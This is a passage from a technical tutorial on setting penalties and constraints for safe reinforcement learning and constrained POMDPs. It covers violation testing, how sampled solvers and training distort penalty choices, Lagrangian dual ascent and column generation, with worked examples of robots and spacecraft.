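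For larger models, the designer has to simulate runs and count violations. Geibel and Wysotzki used 1,000 test runs for each learned tank policy. If the true risk is 10 percent, an estimate from 1,000 runs is usually within about two percentage points of it.

A test with no violations only puts an upper bound on the risk, and the bound depends on the number of runs. If the true violation probability is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent runs is (1 − p)^n. For n = 300, this chance is 5 percent when p is about 1 percent. So 300 runs without a violation show, with 95 percent confidence, only that the risk is below about 1 percent. To show that it is below 0.1 percent, the designer needs about 3,000 such runs.

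When some runs end in a violation, the observed rate has to be well under the limit. Ten violations in 300 runs is a rate of 3.3 percent, but the 95 percent upper bound is about 5.6 percent, which is too high for a 5 percent limit. With eight violations, the upper bound would be below 5 percent.

The final test needs runs that were not used in the search. Suppose the designer tries twenty penalties, each giving a policy with a true risk of 1 percent, and tests each policy 300 times. The chance that a given policy has no violations is about 5 percent, but the chance that at least one of the twenty has none is about 63 percent. If the designer picks that policy and reports that it had no violations, the claim of 95 percent confidence is false.

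Simulated runs also share the model's mistakes. In the earlier example of a dirty lens, the planner predicted a risk of 0.45 percent when the real risk was 3 percent. A simulator that also treated the sensor's errors as independent would give about the same low figure as the planner. In 300 runs with the real sensor, about nine violations would be expected, enough to make the error obvious.

### Repeat the search after every change

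Any change to the rewards, the horizon or the sensor calls for a new search and a new test.

In a simulation by Massiani and colleagues, a satellite with a weak thruster has to stay between two distances from a planet, and the penalty needed to keep it safe depends strongly on the rewards. When the satellite earns 1 point at the target orbit and nothing elsewhere, any penalty above zero is enough. If it earns a point whenever it is near the right distance, whatever its speed, it can collect points while moving too fast to stop, and the necessary penalty is 111. A third reward function subtracts 1 point for high speed and a further amount for using the thruster. The necessary penalty is then 136, even though this reward seems to encourage caution.

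Longer runs give the agent more chances to fail. At M = 100, the robot at the lane follows its two-reading sensor and has a 3 percent risk of collision on a single crossing. If the designer extends the run to ten crossings with independent hazards, and the run continues after a collision without the robot learning of it, the same penalty still favours crossing after every "clear". The chance of at least one collision rises to 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26 percent.

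A different sensor changes the set of available policies. Geibel and Wysotzki trained one tank controller that reads the current level and another that follows a fixed schedule. In their tests, the first could reduce the risk to zero, while the lowest estimated risk for the second was about 2 percent. The second controller's risk also rose much faster as they lowered the penalty. But better information can also raise the risk at a fixed penalty, as the second reading at the lane did.

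### Charge only the runs that go over budget

Some constraints allow a certain amount of harm in each run. For example, a robot may be allowed at most two steps in a marked zone. An ordinary penalty for every unsafe step fits this kind of constraint badly because it also penalizes the two permitted steps. Jiang and colleagues fix this by adding the cost accumulated so far to the state. The agent receives no penalty while this total stays within the budget. When the total first exceeds the budget, the agent loses M points for each unit of cost so far, and it then loses M for each further unit. With a budget of two, a run with two unsafe steps has no penalty and a run with three has a penalty of 3 × M.

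The extra entry in the state lets the agent act differently depending on how much of the limit it has already used. It can take a shortcut through the zone early in the run and then stay out.

Their theorems show that with an infinite penalty, the best policy is the one with the highest reward among those that never go over budget in any run. A finite penalty is enough for weaker requirements, such as keeping the probability of going over budget at or below α. Let C be the budget, and now let R_safe be the best reward of a policy that never goes over it. Any M of at least (R_max − R_safe) / (α × C) then meets the requirement. A run that goes over budget loses more than M × C points, so this is the same as the earlier bound. With a reward gap of 40 and α = 5 percent, such a run has to lose at least 800 points.

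Another theorem covers a limit on expected cost. It replaces α × C with the budget minus the largest average cost any policy can incur when runs that exceed the budget count as zero. This bound is useless if some policy's cost exactly equals the budget in every run, because the difference is then zero and the formula gives no finite penalty.

Jiang and colleagues also vary the penalty for an over-budget run. If every such run gets the same penalty, the best policy is also the best under some limit on the probability of going over budget. If the penalty applies only to the excess, the best policy is also the best under some limit on the expected excess. In both cases the limit shrinks towards zero as M grows. The designer chooses M, which determines the limit, but the theorems don't show that every limit has a matching penalty. For the delivery robot, a 5 percent limit has none. If the constraint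 permits no harm, a fixed penalty for each over-budget run is the ordinary penalty applied once per run, so it still doesn't produce the careful route.

The jumps remain even in an example chosen to show the repair's advantage. *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively*, a 2024 version of the work by Jiang, Mai and colleagues, describes an agent with three paths and a budget of 4. Two paths earn 8 points at a cost of 5, and the third earns 3 points at a cost of 3. The agent must take each path with a probability of at least 0.1.

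An ordinary penalty applies to cost on all three paths, so the agent prefers the third only when 3 − 3M > 8 − 5M, or M > 2.5. The repaired penalty applies only to the first two, so M > 1 is enough. As M passes 1, the expected cost drops from 4.8 to 3.4. (The paper reports 3.8, but its path costs give 3.4.) If the agent took the third path half the time, its expected cost would be exactly 4 and it would earn 5.5 points, compared with 4 points after the drop. Neither penalty makes that mixture the single best choice.

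The experiments combine the repair with two standard learning methods. Safe DQN relies on the penalty alone. Safe SAC also rejects actions whose predicted cost would exceed the budget, so its results don't show how much the penalty contributes. In a grid with pits, where the expected cost could not exceed 2, both methods met the limit after about 1,000 training episodes and earned similar rewards. Two earlier methods for constrained problems exceeded the limit, though one of them earned a higher reward at over twice the permitted cost. On two navigation tasks in the 2024 version, Safe SAC stayed within a budget of 15 and earned the highest reward of the methods tested.

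The repaired penalty can make an agent very cautious, as Safe DQN shows. In a task that involved crossing a square with a puddle in the middle, it always stayed within the limit of eight steps in the puddle but never reached the goal. It also failed in a motorway-merging task, which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the larger state space. With unit costs and a budget of eight, each original state becomes at least ten states, one for each total cost from 0 to 8 and one for being over budget.

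One method reduces caution by lowering the penalty by 5 percent whenever every recent run has stayed under budget, down to a fixed minimum. In the grid with pits, Safe SAC did well with penalties of 1, 5 and 10, but a penalty of 0.001 had almost the same effect as no penalty. The starting value and the minimum may need tuning for each new environment, so the designer still has to search for M.

A large repaired penalty also makes plans more cautious because it enforces the limit on every run, not just on average. Suppose a shortcut leads to three steps in the marked zone in one run out of ten, and to none in the others. Its expected cost is 0.3, far below an average limit of 2, but the penalty rules it out because one run in ten exceeds the limit. This is right for an electric car that must not run out of charge, one of the paper's examples, but wasteful when only the average matters.

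Jiang and colleagues also assume that the agent knows its accumulated cost exactly, which may not be true in a POMDP. A robot with a poor position estimate can't be sure how many steps it has spent in the zone, so its belief has to cover its accumulated cost as well as its position. The planner can then only take into account the probability that the budget is already used up.

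## How approximate solvers and training distort the response

Most of the search methods above rely on a solver that finds the best policy for each penalty. Solvers for large POMDPs often don't find it. They estimate scores from samples or learn a policy by trial and error, and either approach can make a well-chosen M look bad.

### Violations the search never samples

Tree search is a common way to plan in a large POMDP. From the current belief, the planner simulates many possible futures for each action, averages their scores and takes the action with the highest average. A violation affects the average only if it occurs in one of the simulated futures.

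Suppose a shortcut gains 50 points and has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision, and the penalty M is one million points. The expected penalty is 100 points, so the robot should not take the shortcut. If the search simulates the shortcut 1,000 times, the chance that no simulation ends in a collision is 0.9999^1000, or about 90 percent. The search then subtracts nothing, and the robot takes the shortcut. If one simulation ends in a collision, the search subtracts 1,000,000 / 1,000 = 1,000 points, ten times the correct amount. The estimates are right on average, but each search subtracts either nothing or at least 1,000 points. The robot's behaviour therefore varies between runs, even though the belief and the penalty are the same.

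Raising M doesn't help.

| M | Exact planner | Searches that refuse the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| 40,000 | Takes it | 0.5% |
| 100,000 | Takes it | 9.5% |
| 400,000 | Takes it | 9.5% |
| 600,000 | Refuses | 9.5% |
| 10 million | Refuses | 9.5% |

The exact planner switches when the penalty M reaches 50 / 0.0001 = 500,000. In the sampled search, a single collision outweighs the gain once M exceeds 50,000. Above that level, the choice depends only on whether the search samples a collision, which M doesn't affect. The bounds that guarantee a risk limit don't apply because they assume an optimal solver.

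Extra options make this worse. With two such shortcuts, the search rejects both only if it samples a collision on each, which happens less than 1 percent of the time. A robot that waits at the fork and replans at every step has the same problem, because it sets off the first time a search fails to sample a collision.

A huge penalty can also make the search allocate its samples poorly. Many planners choose which action to simulate next by adding a bonus for actions they have tried less often. They scale this bonus to the range of possible scores, so a huge penalty makes it larger. If the range is one million points and an action has received 500 of 1,000 samples, a common formula gives it a bonus of about 117,000 points. A 50-point difference between two actions then has almost no effect, so the search samples good and bad actions evenly.

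With 100,000 samples of the shortcut, the search simulates about ten collisions and rejects the shortcut more than 90 percent of the time at M = 1 million. Two other remedies need fewer samples. If the model gives the probability of failure at each step, the planner can subtract M times that probability, as in the reward that Ayton and Williams defined. Every simulated trip through the shortcut then loses exactly 100 points. The planner can also simulate collisions more often than they happen and reduce their weight to compensate. If it simulates a collision in one trip out of ten and gives each a weight of 1/1,000, the standard deviation of the estimated penalty falls from 316 points to about 9.5, still with 1,000 samples.

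### What a penalty does to training

A reinforcement-learning agent shifts its policy towards actions that scored well, and a large penalty makes those actions hard to identify. Suppose two driving styles differ by 5 points in task reward, both collide in 1 percent of runs, and a collision incurs a penalty of M. The collisions alone give a run's score a standard deviation of about M / 10. The number of runs needed to measure the 5-point difference with a standard error of 2.5 points therefore grows with the square of M, from about 32 runs of each style at M = 100 to about 317,000 at M = 10,000.

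Many methods use a neural network to predict scores. Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues (2019), in *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, warn that a very large weight makes these predicted scores large, and that large values or swings in them can make learning unstable. They keep the scores bounded by dividing by the sum of the weights. For an ordinary penalty, this means maximising (R − M × p) / (1 + M), which has the same best policy as R − M × p. But at M = 1,000 the task reward still has only about a thousandth of the total weight, so the agent needs just as many runs to learn about it.

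An agent trained with a large penalty can also learn to do nothing. Suppose reaching the goal earns 10 points, a collision loses 100, and standing still scores 0. An untrained agent that sets out reaches the goal 5 percent of the time and collides 50 percent of the time, for an average of −49.5. With practice it would reach the goal 95 percent of the time and collide 1 percent of the time, for an average of 8.5. Setting out is therefore the best policy at M = 100, but the agent may learn to stand still before it improves enough for setting out to average above 0. To the designer, this looks like a penalty above a switching value. If collisions in training are harmless, as in a simulator, the designer can start with a small penalty and raise it as the agent improves.

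A penalty that is too small has little effect, and sometimes not the intended one. Bohez and colleagues tested standard benchmark tasks whose reward includes a bonus for gentle control. A simulated humanoid that learned to stand used an average control effort of 37.2 without the bonus and 27.5 with it. When they instead minimised effort while requiring a minimum task reward, effort fell to 5.6 with almost no loss of reward. In the walking task, effort was higher with the bonus (29.6) than without it (26.8). They suggest this may be because of how the benchmark mixes the bonus into the reward.

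### A robot that stood still

The main experiment by Bohez and colleagues (2019) compares fixed penalty weights with a weight that training adjusts automatically. It mostly penalises power use, not safety violations, but the paper reports enough detail to distinguish a true jump in the response from a training failure.

They simulated Minitaur, a four-legged robot, with noisy sensors on rough ground that it could not see. In the fixed-weight version, the reward was the robot's forward speed, capped at a target, minus a coefficient times its power use. The power figure includes a penalty for legs hitting the body. In the other version, training minimised power subject to a minimum speed and adjusted the penalty for falling short. Each entry below gives the error in speed in metres per second, then the power in watts, averaged over four training runs.

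| Target speed | Coefficient 0.003 | 0.001 | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | Learned price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.10 / 36 | −0.01 / 104 | +0.07 / 112 | +0.10 / 245 | +0.01 / 127 |
| 0.3 | −0.30 / 50 | +0.06 / 155 | +0.16 / 213 | +0.24 / 430 | +0.04 / 90 |
| 0.5 | −0.50 / 61 | +0.13 / 251 | +0.13 / 333 | +0.26 / 808 | +0.05 / 143 |

With a coefficient of 0.003, the robot stood still whatever the target speed. With smaller coefficients, it usually went too fast and used more power than the robot with the learned coefficient. The contrast was even greater without the cap on rewarded speed. The robot stood still at 0.003, but at 0.001 it averaged about 1.25 metres per second and reached the end of the course early.

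The learned penalty coefficient had produced a useful policy between these two, a walk at 0.55 metres per second on 143 watts. If the coefficient multiplies the power as reported, that walk scores 0.55 − 0.43 = 0.12 at a coefficient of 0.003 without the cap, while standing still scores −0.16. Training had therefore settled on a worse policy than one the robot could have learned. Of the three policies, the moderate walk scores highest at coefficients from about 0.0011 to 0.0062, so an exact solver would have chosen it, or something better, anywhere in this range.

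With a target of 0.1, standing still at 0.003 is a sensible response, because walking would earn at most 0.1 and even the 104-watt walk in the table incurs a power penalty of 0.31.

The order of learning probably explains much of the difference. The learned penalty coefficient started with nearly all the weight on speed, so the robot learned to walk first and then to save power. With a fixed coefficient of 0.003, it was penalized for using power while it was still walking badly.

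Bohez and colleagues also trained single controllers to follow any target speed up to 0.5. A fixed coefficient of 0.001 gave the smallest speed error for targets from 0.1 to 0.4, but 0.0003 was best for 0.5. The controller with a learned coefficient stayed within 0.05 of all these targets.

### The weight depends on the units of cost

In *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026) trained an agent to explore a grid as evenly as possible while avoiding four holes. Each hole had a cost of 50 and every other square a cost of −0.001, and the average cost had to be at most zero. Their penalty was a weight β times the square of any excess over that limit, so a policy within the limit incurred no penalty.

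They first tried values of β from 0.0005 to 0.01. After cutting the cost of a hole from 50 to 2, they needed a larger β for similar results and tried values 25 times as large. That factor would exactly restore the original charge if the penalty were applied per violation, but this penalty squares the cost, so restoring the charge for the same excess time in the holes would take a factor of 25², or 625.

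The lower cost also loosened the limit. At a cost of 50 per hole, an average of zero allows the agent to spend about 1/50,000 of its time in holes, compared with 1/2,000 at a cost of 2. A designer who rescales a cost therefore has to check the limit as well as the weight.

Once β was large enough, raising it further barely changed how well the agent explored, but it made training longer. Between β = 0.005 and β = 100, training rose from about 2,200 rounds to 10,000. The increase is steeper in the paper's proof, where, for large β, the number of updates grows in proportion to β and the number of runs per update grows with β². According to the paper, though, fewer runs are probably enough in practice.

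This tolerance for large weights doesn't carry over to a fixed penalty M, because M keeps pushing towards less risk even when the risk is already within the limit. The goal of even exploration also favours randomised policies, which can change gradually, so the jumps between deterministic policies don't occur.

Chaudhary, Armellin and colleagues (2026) balanced several weights at once in *Distribution-Agnostic Robust Trajectory Optimization via Chance-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a policy to correct a spacecraft's planned route from Earth to Mars when its starting position and speed are uncertain. The weights were 40 for fuel, 400 for exceeding the engine limit, 100 for missing Mars and 50 million for too much spread in the final position and speed. The last weight is so large because it multiplies a tiny quantity. The tolerance was one millionth, which comes to 50 points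 when multiplied by the weight. In their second task, landing a rocket, the weight for spread was 100.

With the weights they chose, every spacecraft in 100,000 simulated transfers came close enough to Mars for its gravity to dominate, and the 95th-percentile fuel use was 5.5 percent lower than with a published method. But they concede that their approach shifts part of the design work onto choosing the measures, the weights and the scaling.

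They also reduce the sampling problem by penalising a percentile. For a 5 percent risk limit, they simulate 512 runs, find the value that 95 percent of them stay at or below, and subtract a penalty if that value is higher than allowed. About 25 runs lie above that value, enough for a usable estimate. With a risk limit of 1 in 10,000, 512 runs would usually include no violation.

### Penalties that err in both directions

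*CSPO* compares its own method with eleven others on nine simulated robot tasks, with an average cost limit of 25 and five training runs per task. Two of the penalty methods, IPO and EPO, show opposite ways a penalty can go wrong. IPO's penalty rises steeply as the cost approaches the limit, while EPO uses a separate neural network to set its penalty. The table compares them with CSPO and with PPO-Lag, which learns a multiplier for the constraint. Each entry gives the average cost, then the reward.

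| Task | IPO | EPO | PPO-Lag | CSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 26.6 / 3,124 | 13.9 / 2,755 | 24.3 / 3,134 | 24.5 / 3,232 |
| Humanoid | 30.4 / 6,270 | 13.1 / 5,746 | 25.5 / 6,415 | 18.0 / 6,497 |
| HalfCheetah | 23.8 / 1,826 | 10.9 / 2,102 | 24.6 / 1,841 | 15.5 / 2,008 |
| CarButton | 34.7 / 1.13 | 24.2 / 0.14 | 25.8 / 0.52 | 23.4 / 0.70 |
| PointGoal | 27.5 / 23.4 | 24.6 / 20.2 | 22.0 / 21.8 | 23.7 / 23.8 |

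IPO exceeded the cost limit in eight of the nine tasks. EPO stayed within it in eight, but used only about half of the permitted cost in four of the five walking and running tasks. It also earned less reward than CSPO everywhere except HalfCheetah. PPO-Lag exceeded the limit in four tasks, while CSPO met it in all nine.

CSPO also learns a penalty weight but adds a correction whenever the cost is over the limit. The correction is α times the excess, divided by the square of how steeply the cost changes with the policy. If a small change in the policy would cut the cost a lot, the correction is small, which avoids overshooting. The designer still has to choose α, which was 0.85 in the experiments on walking and running and 0.3 in those on navigation.

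The evidence that learned multipliers work better than penalties is mixed. The CSPO results come from the method's own developers, and on HalfCheetah EPO earned more reward with a lower cost. Wolf and colleagues found the opposite ranking in the grid with holes. Late in training, their fixed weight kept the excess cost to 0.01 or less in 92 percent of checks, compared with 51 percent for a method with a learned multiplier. Neither comparison includes a fixed penalty M for each violation.

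### Telling a true jump from solver noise

Running the solver several times at the same M, with different random seeds, shows whether its answer is stable. If it gives the wrong answer 10 percent of the time, five runs will all give the right answer 59 percent of the time, and it takes about 29 runs to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one wrong answer. The designer should look at each run separately, because if three runs produce a robot that crosses and two produce one that stands still, the average looks like a moderate policy that none of the runs found.

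More samples help distinguish a true jump from noise. Suppose the delivery robot estimates the direct route's collision risk by sampling. The exact planner switches to the detour at M = 400.

| M | Chooses detour, 1,000 samples | Overall violation probability | Chooses detour, 100,000 samples | Overall violation probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 350 | 6% | 9.4% | 0% | 10% |
| 390 | 40% | 6% | Under 1% | 10% |
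| 410 | 60% | 4% | Over 99% | Under 0.1% |
| 450 | 89% | 1.1% | 100% | 0 |

With 1,000 samples, noise makes the robot choose almost at random near the switching value, which hides the jump. A designer with a 6 percent risk limit might settle on M = 390 and then find that a better solver raises the risk to 10 percent at the same penalty. More samples make a true jump sharper, but a gap that appears only because the solver misses policies in between should start to fill in.

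When two runs at the same M return different policies, the designer can estimate each policy's reward R and violation probability p in a separate, larger simulation and compare their scores, R − M × p. If the scores are nearly equal, M is close to a switching value. If one is clearly higher, the solver failed in the run with the lower score. At M = 300, for example, the direct route scores 70 and the detour 60, so a solver that returns the detour has made a mistake. The same comparison revealed the solver's failure in the example of the robot that stood still.

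Extra samples may not help an agent that no longer attempts the task. The designer can instead train at the same M from two starting points, a cautious policy and one that already does the task. If each run roughly keeps its starting policy and the two runs score differently, training is stuck.

The most direct check is to run both the exact and the approximate solver on a version of the problem small enough to solve exactly, with fewer positions, decisions and sensor readings. For the robot at the lane with the two-reading sensor, the exact switching values are 17.1 and 236.7. If the approximate solver switches at about the same penalties, the jumps come from the small problem itself. If it switches elsewhere or gives different answers at the same M, the error comes from the solver.

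The small problem has to keep the features that matter. Removing a rare collision also removes the sampling error it causes, and reducing a graded sensor to two readings creates jumps that the full problem doesn't have. The designer can test for these jumps by solving the small problem with 2, 4, 8 and 16 readings. If a jump shrinks each time, it came from the simplification.

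## Stating the limit separately and letting the solver find the price

A better solver makes a true jump sharper, so a designer who has found one has to change the problem. A constrained POMDP keeps the safety limit as a separate input. It has a reward function, a cost function and a limit ĉ on expected cost. With C(π) for the expected total cost of policy π, the problem is

maximise R(π), subject to C(π) ≤ ĉ.

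If the first violation has a cost of 1 and everything else has a cost of 0, then without discounting C(π) is the probability of a violation and ĉ is the highest probability allowed.

The solver sets the penalty itself, adjusting it until the limit holds. Raising the limit slightly then raises average risk and reward only slightly, so average risk no longer jumps. The jump between policies remains, because the solver often meets the limit by choosing at random between two policies, one riskier than the limit and one safer.

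### The price inside the problem

Solvers reduce the constrained problem to ordinary POMDPs by means of the Lagrangian, a function that adds the limit to the objective:

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ × (C(π) − ĉ).

The multiplier λ is zero or more and sets the penalty per unit of cost. For a fixed λ, the term λ × ĉ is constant, so the policy that maximises L is the best policy at a penalty of λ. But the solver can change λ, and it uses the limit ĉ to decide whether to raise or lower it.

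Let D(λ) be the highest value of L that any policy reaches at λ. As with the delivery robot, D(λ) is never below the reward of a policy that meets the limit, and its lowest value equals the best reward that randomised policies can earn within the limit. The solver therefore looks for the λ that minimises D. *Monte-Carlo Tree Search for Constrained POMDPs* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2018) proves that D is convex and consists of straight pieces, so a search that always moves downhill can't get stuck at a false minimum.

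Take the robot at the vehicle lane with its two-reading sensor, and suppose the risk limit is 10 percent. Always crossing earns 10 points with a 20 percent risk, following the sensor earns 7.1 with a 3 percent risk, and never crossing earns nothing with no risk. D(λ) is the highest of

10 − 0.10λ, 7.1 + 0.07λ and 0.10λ.

D is lowest, at 8.29, where the first two expressions are equal, which happens at λ = 2.9 / 0.17, or about 17.1. This λ is the switching value between always crossing and following the sensor, so the solver uses the limit to decide how to mix them. If the robot uses the always-cross policy with probability q and otherwise follows the sensor, its risk is 0.20q + 0.03 × (1 − q). This reaches the limit of 0.10 when q is about 0.41, and the average reward is then 8.29. Following the sensor, which is the best deterministic policy under the limit, earns 1.19 points less.

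The multiplier λ also shows how much the best reward changes when the limit changes. Allowing one more percentage point of risk raises the best reward by 0.17 points at a limit of 10 percent, and by 2.4 points at a limit of 2 percent, where λ is about 237. A designer negotiating the limit with a regulator can use these figures, which a search over fixed penalties gives only indirectly.

### Why two policies are enough

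A linear program maximises a weighted sum of variables while keeping other weighted sums within limits. Walraven and Spaan (2018), in *Column Generation Algorithms for Constrained POMDPs*, use a linear program from Yost and Washburn (2000) that has one variable for each deterministic policy. The variable x_π is the probability that the agent uses policy π for the whole run:

maximise Σ x_π × R(π), subject to Σ x_π × C(π) ≤ ĉ and Σ x_π = 1, with every x_π ≥ 0.

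This program has two constraints, apart from the rule that probabilities can't be negative. If a linear program has a solution, it has one with no more non-zero variables than constraints, so the agent never needs more than two policies.

The same count applies to a fleet of n robots that act independently but share one limit on their total expected cost. The program then has n + 1 constraints, one for the shared limit and one for each robot's probabilities. Each robot needs at least one policy, which leaves room for only one extra, so Walraven and Spaan conclude that at most one robot has to randomise. In a fleet of 100 delivery robots with a shared limit on expected collisions, at least 99 could follow fixed policies, which weakens the objection that randomised behaviour is hard to explain or repeat.

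Lee and colleagues describe another linear program, in which each variable is the expected number of times that the agent takes a particular action in a particular belief, with later times discounted. Expected reward and cost are weighted sums of these numbers, and further equations ensure that the agent visits each belief exactly as often as its earlier actions lead there. For the robot at the lane, the solution is to cross after every "clear" reading, which uses 0.03 of the allowed risk, and after 41 percent of "hazard" readings, which uses the other 0.07. The robot can therefore toss its coin either before it starts or only after a "hazard" reading, with the same risk and reward.

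Neither program is practical to write out in full for a large problem, because the number of policies is enormous and the number of beliefs may be infinite. So the solvers described below work with only a small part at a time.

### The extra work of avoiding randomisation

In the example by Kim and colleagues, waiting one step earned 0.81 and randomising earned 0.95. More generally, for any cost limit ĉ between the discount factor γ and 1, the best deterministic policy earns 0.9 × γ and the randomised one earns ĉ. The deterministic policy can't use the part of the limit above γ.

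Deterministic policies are harder to compute. Kim and colleagues describe a method that Isom, Meyn and Braatz published in 2008. It builds plans backwards from the last decision and stores the reward and cost of each. It keeps a new plan only if there is a belief at which the plan meets the limit and has a higher reward than every stored plan that also meets the limit there. Checking this requires a yes-or-no variable for each stored plan, because a stored plan may meet the limit at one belief and break it at another.

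In an ordinary POMDP, the corresponding test is a linear program, which computers solve quickly. The yes-or-no variables turn it into a mixed-integer program, whose worst-case running time grows exponentially with the number of those variables. With thirty stored plans, the variables have about a billion possible combinations of values. Those thirty plans can also generate up to 2 × 30³ = 54,000 new ones if there are two actions and three observations, and each new plan needs its own test.

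The method's second drawback is that it can miss even the best deterministic policy, because it discards any partial plan whose own cost exceeds the limit, even if the agent rarely needs that plan. Suppose the limit is 0.1, the agent reaches a dangerous corridor in one run out of ten, and the best plan from there has a cost of 0.5. The corridor adds only 0.05 to the expected cost of the run, but the method rejects the plan.

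Allowing randomisation doesn't make every method fast. Kim and colleagues say their exact algorithm is only of theoretical interest, because its test is also hard to solve. Their practical algorithm tests plans at only a sample of beliefs, which reduces each test to a linear program.

### Dual ascent, one round at a time

The simplest way to find λ is dual ascent. Lee and colleagues give it as a loop with three steps:

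1. Solve an ordinary POMDP with reward R − λ × C.
2. Compute the expected cost of the resulting policy.
3. Add α × (C − ĉ) to λ, and set λ to zero if the result is negative.

The multiplier rises when the policy exceeds the limit and falls when the policy stays under it. The step size α sets how fast the multiplier changes.

For the robot at the lane, suppose α is 10 and λ starts at 0. In each of the first 18 rounds, the robot always crosses, which puts its risk 0.10 over the limit, so λ rises by 1. Once λ reaches 18, the robot follows its sensor, which puts its risk 0.07 under the limit, so λ falls by 0.7.

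| Round | λ | Best policy | Risk | Next λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 17.0 | Always cross | 20% | 18.0 |
| 19 | 18.0 | Follow the sensor | 3% | 17.3 |
| 20 | 17.3 | Follow the sensor | 3% | 16.6 |
| 21 | 16.6 | Always cross | 20% | 17.6 |
| 22 | 17.6 | Follow the sensor | 3% | 16.9 |
| 23 | 16.9 | Always cross | 20% | 17.9 |

From round 19 on, λ oscillates around 17.1 in a pattern that repeats every 17 rounds. In each cycle, the robot uses the riskier policy of always crossing in seven rounds, or 41 percent of the time, and follows its sensor in the other ten. Its average risk is 10 percent and its average reward is 8.29. The loop produces the right proportions because λ rises by 1 in each of the seven rounds and falls by 0.7 in each of the ten, so the changes cancel.

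A smaller α narrows the oscillation of λ, but the robot still alternates between the same two policies. If the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, λ converges to 17.1. The policy still doesn't converge, so a designer who keeps the last one gets a risk of either 20 percent or 3 percent. The designer should instead keep both policies and choose between them at random with the right probability.

The 18 risky rounds at the start also affect the average. Each round changes λ by α times the amount over or under the limit, so as long as λ never has to be reset to zero, the average excess after K rounds is

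(final λ − starting λ) / (α × K).

For the robot, this is about 1.7 percentage points after 100 rounds and 0.17 after 1,000. The excess does no harm in a simulator, but if the robot carries out each round in a real warehouse, it will have more collisions than the limit allows. Starting with λ well above 17.1 makes the early rounds too cautious instead.

### A limit on the average

No policy the robot uses in this loop has a risk of 10 percent. The limit holds for the average over many rounds, or for a plan that includes the coin toss, but not for every policy on its own.

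Arief, Akarma and Irfan (2026) say in *Dijkstra as an Oracle for Online Stochastic Shortest Path Navigation* that their method, DORA-S, meets the constraint "in the time averaged sense", but not with every policy it uses. They tested it on a simulated warehouse robot that knows its position but has to learn how costly each part of the map is. The shortest route goes through a zone where people pick goods, and contact with a person ends the run. After each run, DORA-S adjusts λ based on the actual outcome. With a contact limit of 10 percent and a given step size, one contact raises λ as much as nine safe runs lower it.

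Tightening the limit from 30 percent to 2 percent reduced the mean contact rate from 26.8 percent to 1.1 percent and raised the mean cost of a run from 22.41 to 33.99. At intermediate limits, the mean contact rate stayed within the limit, but individual test instances could exceed it. No deterministic route on the warehouse map has a contact rate near 15 percent, so the best single policy under the limit takes a much longer, safer route. By using different routes in different runs, DORA-S had an average cost of 25.49, compared with 29.35 for that single policy. The three delivery routes had the same gap in contact rates, and the coin toss filled it in the same way.

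Kim and colleagues' solver tracks the cost that the agent may still incur, which they call the admissible cost. When the solver picks between two plans at random, it resets this allowance to the expected cost of the plan it picked. The robot at the lane starts with an allowance of 0.10. If the solver picks always crossing, the allowance rises to 0.20, and if it picks following the sensor, the allowance falls to 0.03. The limit applies to the average over the two plans, which is still 0.10, so by the solver's definition the robot is within its limit even when the picked plan carries twice the permitted risk.

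The solver also updates the allowance with expected costs, not the costs the agent actually incurs. An agent that has incurred higher costs than expected therefore doesn't become more careful. Designers who want the limit to hold in each situation, not just from the start, need a different constraint.

### Building the mixture policy by policy

Dual ascent moves λ in small steps and needs many solves. Column generation, which Yost and Washburn proposed for constrained POMDPs, uses the linear program over policies to jump straight to a promising price. It starts with one safe policy and repeats the following steps:

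1. Solve the linear program with only the policies found so far. This gives the best mixture of them and a price λ for the limit.
2. Solve an ordinary POMDP at that price.
3. Add the resulting policy to the program.

Column generation ends when the price stops changing. It gets its name because each policy is a column in the table of numbers that defines the linear program. For the robot at the lane with a 10 percent limit, three POMDP solves are enough.

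| Policies in the program | Best mixture | Reward | λ | Best policy at λ | Upper bound on reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never cross | Never cross | 0 | 0 | Always cross | 10 |
| Never cross, always cross | Half of each | 5 | 50 | Follow the sensor | 10 |
| All three | 41% always cross, 59% follow the sensor | 8.29 | 17.1 | Tie between the two in the mixture | 8.29 |

The reward of the current mixture is a lower bound on the best possible reward, and the lowest D(λ) found so far is an upper bound. When the two bounds are equal, no better mixture exists. Whenever the program mixes two policies, its price is the penalty at which they tie. Column generation therefore automates the earlier test for a real jump, in which the designer solved the problem at that penalty and checked for a better policy.

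Walraven and Spaan prove that the procedure finds the best solution after a finite number of steps if every POMDP is solved exactly. Large problems can't be solved exactly, so they use an approximate solver and convert its answer into a graph that specifies an action at each node and the next node for each observation. The linear program needs the graph's exact reward and cost, which they can compute. They also correct the upper bound, because an approximate solver may underestimate the best score at a given price, which would make the bound too low.

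They used a fixed number of decisions and no discounting, arguing that discounted use of a resource has no clear meaning in practice. This setup also lets the designer limit the probability of an event directly.

In their navigation tests, a robot could move or stand still at each step and earned 1,000 points for reaching a goal within ten steps. The limit applied to the expected number of moves. They compared column generation with CALP, an earlier solver that uses a linear program over a set of beliefs. The table gives the results for a limit of four moves.

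| Problem | Column generation | Upper bound | CALP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | 950.0 | 950.0 | 950.0 |
| 4x3 | 815.6 | 815.7 | 811.2 |
| Maze20 | 182.5 | 197.0 | 62.0 |
| Hallway | 240.2 | 342.4 | 88.7 |

Both methods solved the smallest problems exactly. On Maze20, column generation found a policy with almost three times the reward of CALP's, in half the time. On Hallway, its policy again had a far higher reward, but the upper bound is so high that a much better policy may exist.

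They also planned repairs for several bridges whose condition the planner can't observe exactly, with a shared limit on expected spending. For six bridges, they set the limit at 80 percent and then at 20 percent of what an unconstrained planner would spend. Tightening the limit reduced the expected reward, which depends on the condition of the bridges, by only 11 percent. The tighter limit was 572, and expected spending equaled it, with a standard deviation of 82 over a million simulated runs. Many of those runs must therefore have gone over budget, even though the solution meets the constraint on expected spending.

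### Adjusting the price during a tree search

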